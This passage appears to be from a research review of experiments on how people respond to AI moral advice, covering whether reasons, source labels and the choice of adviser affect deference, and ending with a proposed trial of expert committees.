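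| No reasons | A neutral restatement of the dilemma | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated | 7 points less selfish |

The figure for good reasons follows from the paper's combined average for the first two groups. The difference between those groups was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly deferred after checking only that the advice seemed "good enough".

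*Justification optional* (2026), a larger experiment, found a similar result. It gave 1,269 people advice on a dilemma in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice a life. People were no more likely to accept the advice when it came with reasons, even if they believed the adviser was human. The tendency may therefore have little to do with AI.

One ground for doubting that good reasons add nothing is that the estimate is imprecise. Each group had about 220 people, and a rough calculation from the published figures does not rule out a real advantage of up to seven points, which would double the effect of a bare recommendation.

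The other problem is that the version with "no reasons" did contain one. It recommended "the choice where you sell the laptop for more money" and repeated both prices. More money is the main reason for choosing that option, so readers could have supplied the argument themselves and found it convincing. The same would happen if a model recommended giving the bed to "the patient who arrived first". A better test would use dilemmas where the strongest reason isn't obvious from the description.

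One smaller experiment found that reasons did matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) told participants in Moscow that an AI was answering moral dilemmas alongside them, and played recorded answers that went against common opinion. People conformed considerably more when each answer came with a sentence or two of justification (a difference of 0.80 standard deviations). But the messages with reasons were also longer and cited philosophical principles, which may have made the supposed AI sound more authoritative. Landes and colleagues, by contrast, had matched the length of their texts. The Moscow paper's scoring is also hard to interpret, because it measures distance from answers derived from an uninfluenced control group, yet counts a *smaller* distance as more conformity.

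People's own accounts don't settle whether explanations persuade them. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study said that advice with good reasons made them rethink more than advice without reasons, but their answers did not change detectably more. Most also said that they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that people underestimate how much a chatbot's moral advice influences them. A committee that wants to know whether a rationale swayed its members should therefore record their votes before they read it, instead of asking them afterwards.

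### What the absurd reasons show about reading

The third group provides some evidence that reviewers read the reasons. Absurd reasons, such as those about sentient laptops, pushed participants away from the advice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, so it needs replication, but the 14-point gap between absurd reasons and no reasons is hard to explain unless people read the text.

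It is less clear how carefully they read it, because the same advice mentioned alien observers and fortune-telling squirrels, which people can reject without weighing an argument. The faults that worry a committee are harder to see, like the omissions that most people missed in the planted-fault study. A rationale that leaves out the ambulance error contains nothing absurd and would probably pass as good enough. Landes and colleagues did not test plausible but unsound reasons, which matter most here.

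Together, the second and third studies also suggest that people judge each piece of advice separately. Nonsense put them off when it was in the advice itself, but not when it was in the adviser's previous answers. If reviewers behave the same way, someone who catches a model inventing a fact in one case may be no more cautious about its next rationale.

### Believing that a machine wrote it

Landes and colleagues controlled what participants knew about the source. In ordinary use, people may have to guess. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) tested how well people guess the source and whether their guesses are associated with agreement.

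The researchers collected yes-or-no verdicts and short justifications from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 on 60 scenarios. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as when to buy a computer. Others involved indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley, or direct personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. Then 230 lay participants from Britain and the United States each read about 45 responses, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for correct guesses.

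Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, where guessing would give 50%. The newer model was easier to spot partly because it tended to repeat the wording of the question. Another group saw the older model's responses after GPT-3.5 had shortened them and added typing errors. That group was less accurate but still did better than chance.

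On scenarios involving direct personal harm, participants agreed more with the newer model's responses than with people's. The agreement score averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification, so this result doesn't show that the model gave better reasons. In these scenarios the model also endorsed sacrificing someone less often than people did, and participants may have just liked its verdicts more.

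Participants generally agreed less with responses that they *thought* an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. The difference was not significant for the newer model's set of responses on direct personal harm. Garcia and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias against AI. However, participants formed these beliefs themselves, so those who disliked a justification may have concluded for that reason that an AI wrote it.

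Assigning the label at random avoids this problem. Landes and colleagues did so and found no significant effect on judgements. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) found a modest effect on preferences. The study compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Before seeing any advice, lay participants favoured a human adviser in 72.6% of their choices. Those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources favoured the human's in 53.2% of choices, and those who saw them unlabelled did so in 46.3%. Committee members may like a rationale a little less if they are told that a model wrote it, but telling them gives little protection against being persuaded by it.

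People may prefer some explanations partly for their style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues had American adults rate pairs of moral explanations, then told them that a computer had written one of each pair. Participants preferred the computer's explanations, and once told, about 80% of them could identify the computer's more than half the time, according to The Psychologist. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the writing style. This is plausible, since undergraduates wrote the competing explanations. In the planted-fault study, a confident tone also led people to report fewer errors.

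The GPT-3.5 models are now several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues warn that detection rates and preferences may differ for newer systems.

### Advisers that share a person's verdict or reasons

If people often defer, it matters which advisers they choose to hear from. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 lay participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant completed a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each between two opposing values. The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value as the verdict that participant's values favoured.

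GPT-5.5 wrote the replies of three advisers to each dilemma. In one dilemma, a friend's 30th birthday party conflicts with preparing for an important presentation at work. The table below shows the replies for someone who scores higher on benevolence than on achievement. Participants picked the adviser they would want to ask, and the last column gives each adviser's share of those choices across all eight dilemmas.

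| What the adviser shared | Recommendation | Reason given | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reasons | Go to the party | Your friend needs you beside her | 31% |
| Verdict only | Go to the party | It shows that you can perform under pressure | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | You would be too depleted to be warm or present | 40% |

The adviser that shared a person's reasons but not their verdict was the most popular, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about.

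This doesn't show that people care more about reasons than verdicts. When two advisers gave the same verdict, sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%). Together those two received 60% of the choices, so they may have split the support of people who wanted that verdict. Adding a fourth adviser that shared neither the verdict nor the reasons would have shown whether the most popular adviser led because of its reasons or just because it was the only one to disagree.

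Another, less flattering explanation is that people may welcome arguments that let them do what they are tempted to do with a clear conscience. Most participants (88%) put concern for others above self-enhancement, so in half of the dilemmas the popular adviser would usually have given them a caring reason for the self-serving option. In one such reply, the adviser argued for taking a well-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because "from inside" one could press for better conduct. The preference for this adviser was stronger in that half of the dilemmas than in the other, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

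In the second part of the study, participants chose among the same three advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would recommend, and could now refuse all three. They did so 12% of the time when choosing an adviser to consult, 27% when choosing one to draft a message for them to edit, and 38% when choosing one to act alone. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting alone, because both covered the same six tasks, including screening job applicants and apologising to a friend. The earlier favourite lost its lead, and no adviser was significantly ahead of the others.

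So people who like an adviser's reasons may still not want it to decide for them. If a hospital committee appreciates a model's rationales, that doesn't mean it consents to the model allocating beds. All these choices were hypothetical, though, and people might delegate more or less when the task is real.

### Choosing an adviser and checking one

People choosing an adviser can pick a reply for any reason, but people checking one have to decide whether its facts are true and whether its reasons support its verdict, and may have to reject every reply. Park and colleagues' participants had no facts to verify, and none of the replies was a known error for them to catch. The 40% therefore measures the appeal of a certain kind of advice, not its soundness.

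Participants' reasons for choosing an overall favourite adviser sometimes did not fit how that adviser was set up to argue. Of 95 explanations, 31 said that the adviser matched the writer's own thinking, values or choices, but 12 of those 31 had picked the adviser that argued from the value they ranked lower. Another 18 praised their favourite for considering several sides fairly, although GPT-5.5 had been instructed to argue for one option in every reply without mentioning the merits of the other.

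The difference between reasons can also be hard to see. Before the main study, 42 lay annotators checked a larger set of replies and identified the intended value in 94% of individual replies. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option for different reasons, they rated the difference at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different). The fairness and clear-rule rationales for the bed are such a pair. A member who reads one after the other may notice mainly that both favour the first arrival, and miss that the ambulance error, once discovered, should undermine only one of them.

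### From lay participants to experts

Most of these participants had no training in ethics and no responsibility for the outcome. Experts might defer less, because they know more objections and have to defend their decisions to colleagues. Park and colleagues found that people with stronger value priorities more often refused advisers for consulting and drafting, and an experienced ethicist may well have firm priorities. But Landes and colleagues suggest people may be especially likely to defer in bioethics, where the details are complex and the outcomes uncertain. An intensive-care doctor with ten minutes between patients also has good reason to accept a rationale that seems good enough.

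Meincke and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. They recruited a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions, 17 of whom responded. Eleven chose between GPT-4's advice and the columnist's without knowing which was which, and they preferred GPT-4's in 55.5% of cases, compared with 59.6% for lay participants. Eleven experts are too few to rule out a clear preference in either direction. The experts were judging how useful the advice was. The researchers did not measure whether it changed their minds or whether they would have noticed a flaw in it.

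The results from lay people are more useful for designing a trial with experts than for predicting its outcome. Clinicians and ethicists could vote on cases like the bed case, read a model's verdict, and vote again. One group would see the verdict alone, another would see it with a complete rationale, and a third with a rationale that left out the ambulance error. The case notes would mention the error for every group. The verdict should be one that most experts don't already favour, so that enough of them could switch to it.

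If the complete rationale moved experts no further than the verdict alone, that would suggest they were deferring to the model, provided the trial was large enough to detect a modest difference. If the incomplete rationale moved them as far as the complete one, the omission would not have made it less persuasive. A later vote would show whether any change lasted. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, advice from robots shifted moral choices as much as human advice did, but people often moved back towards their first preference when they received different input. Committee members give each other such input when they disagree, so the trial should record votes before and after discussion.
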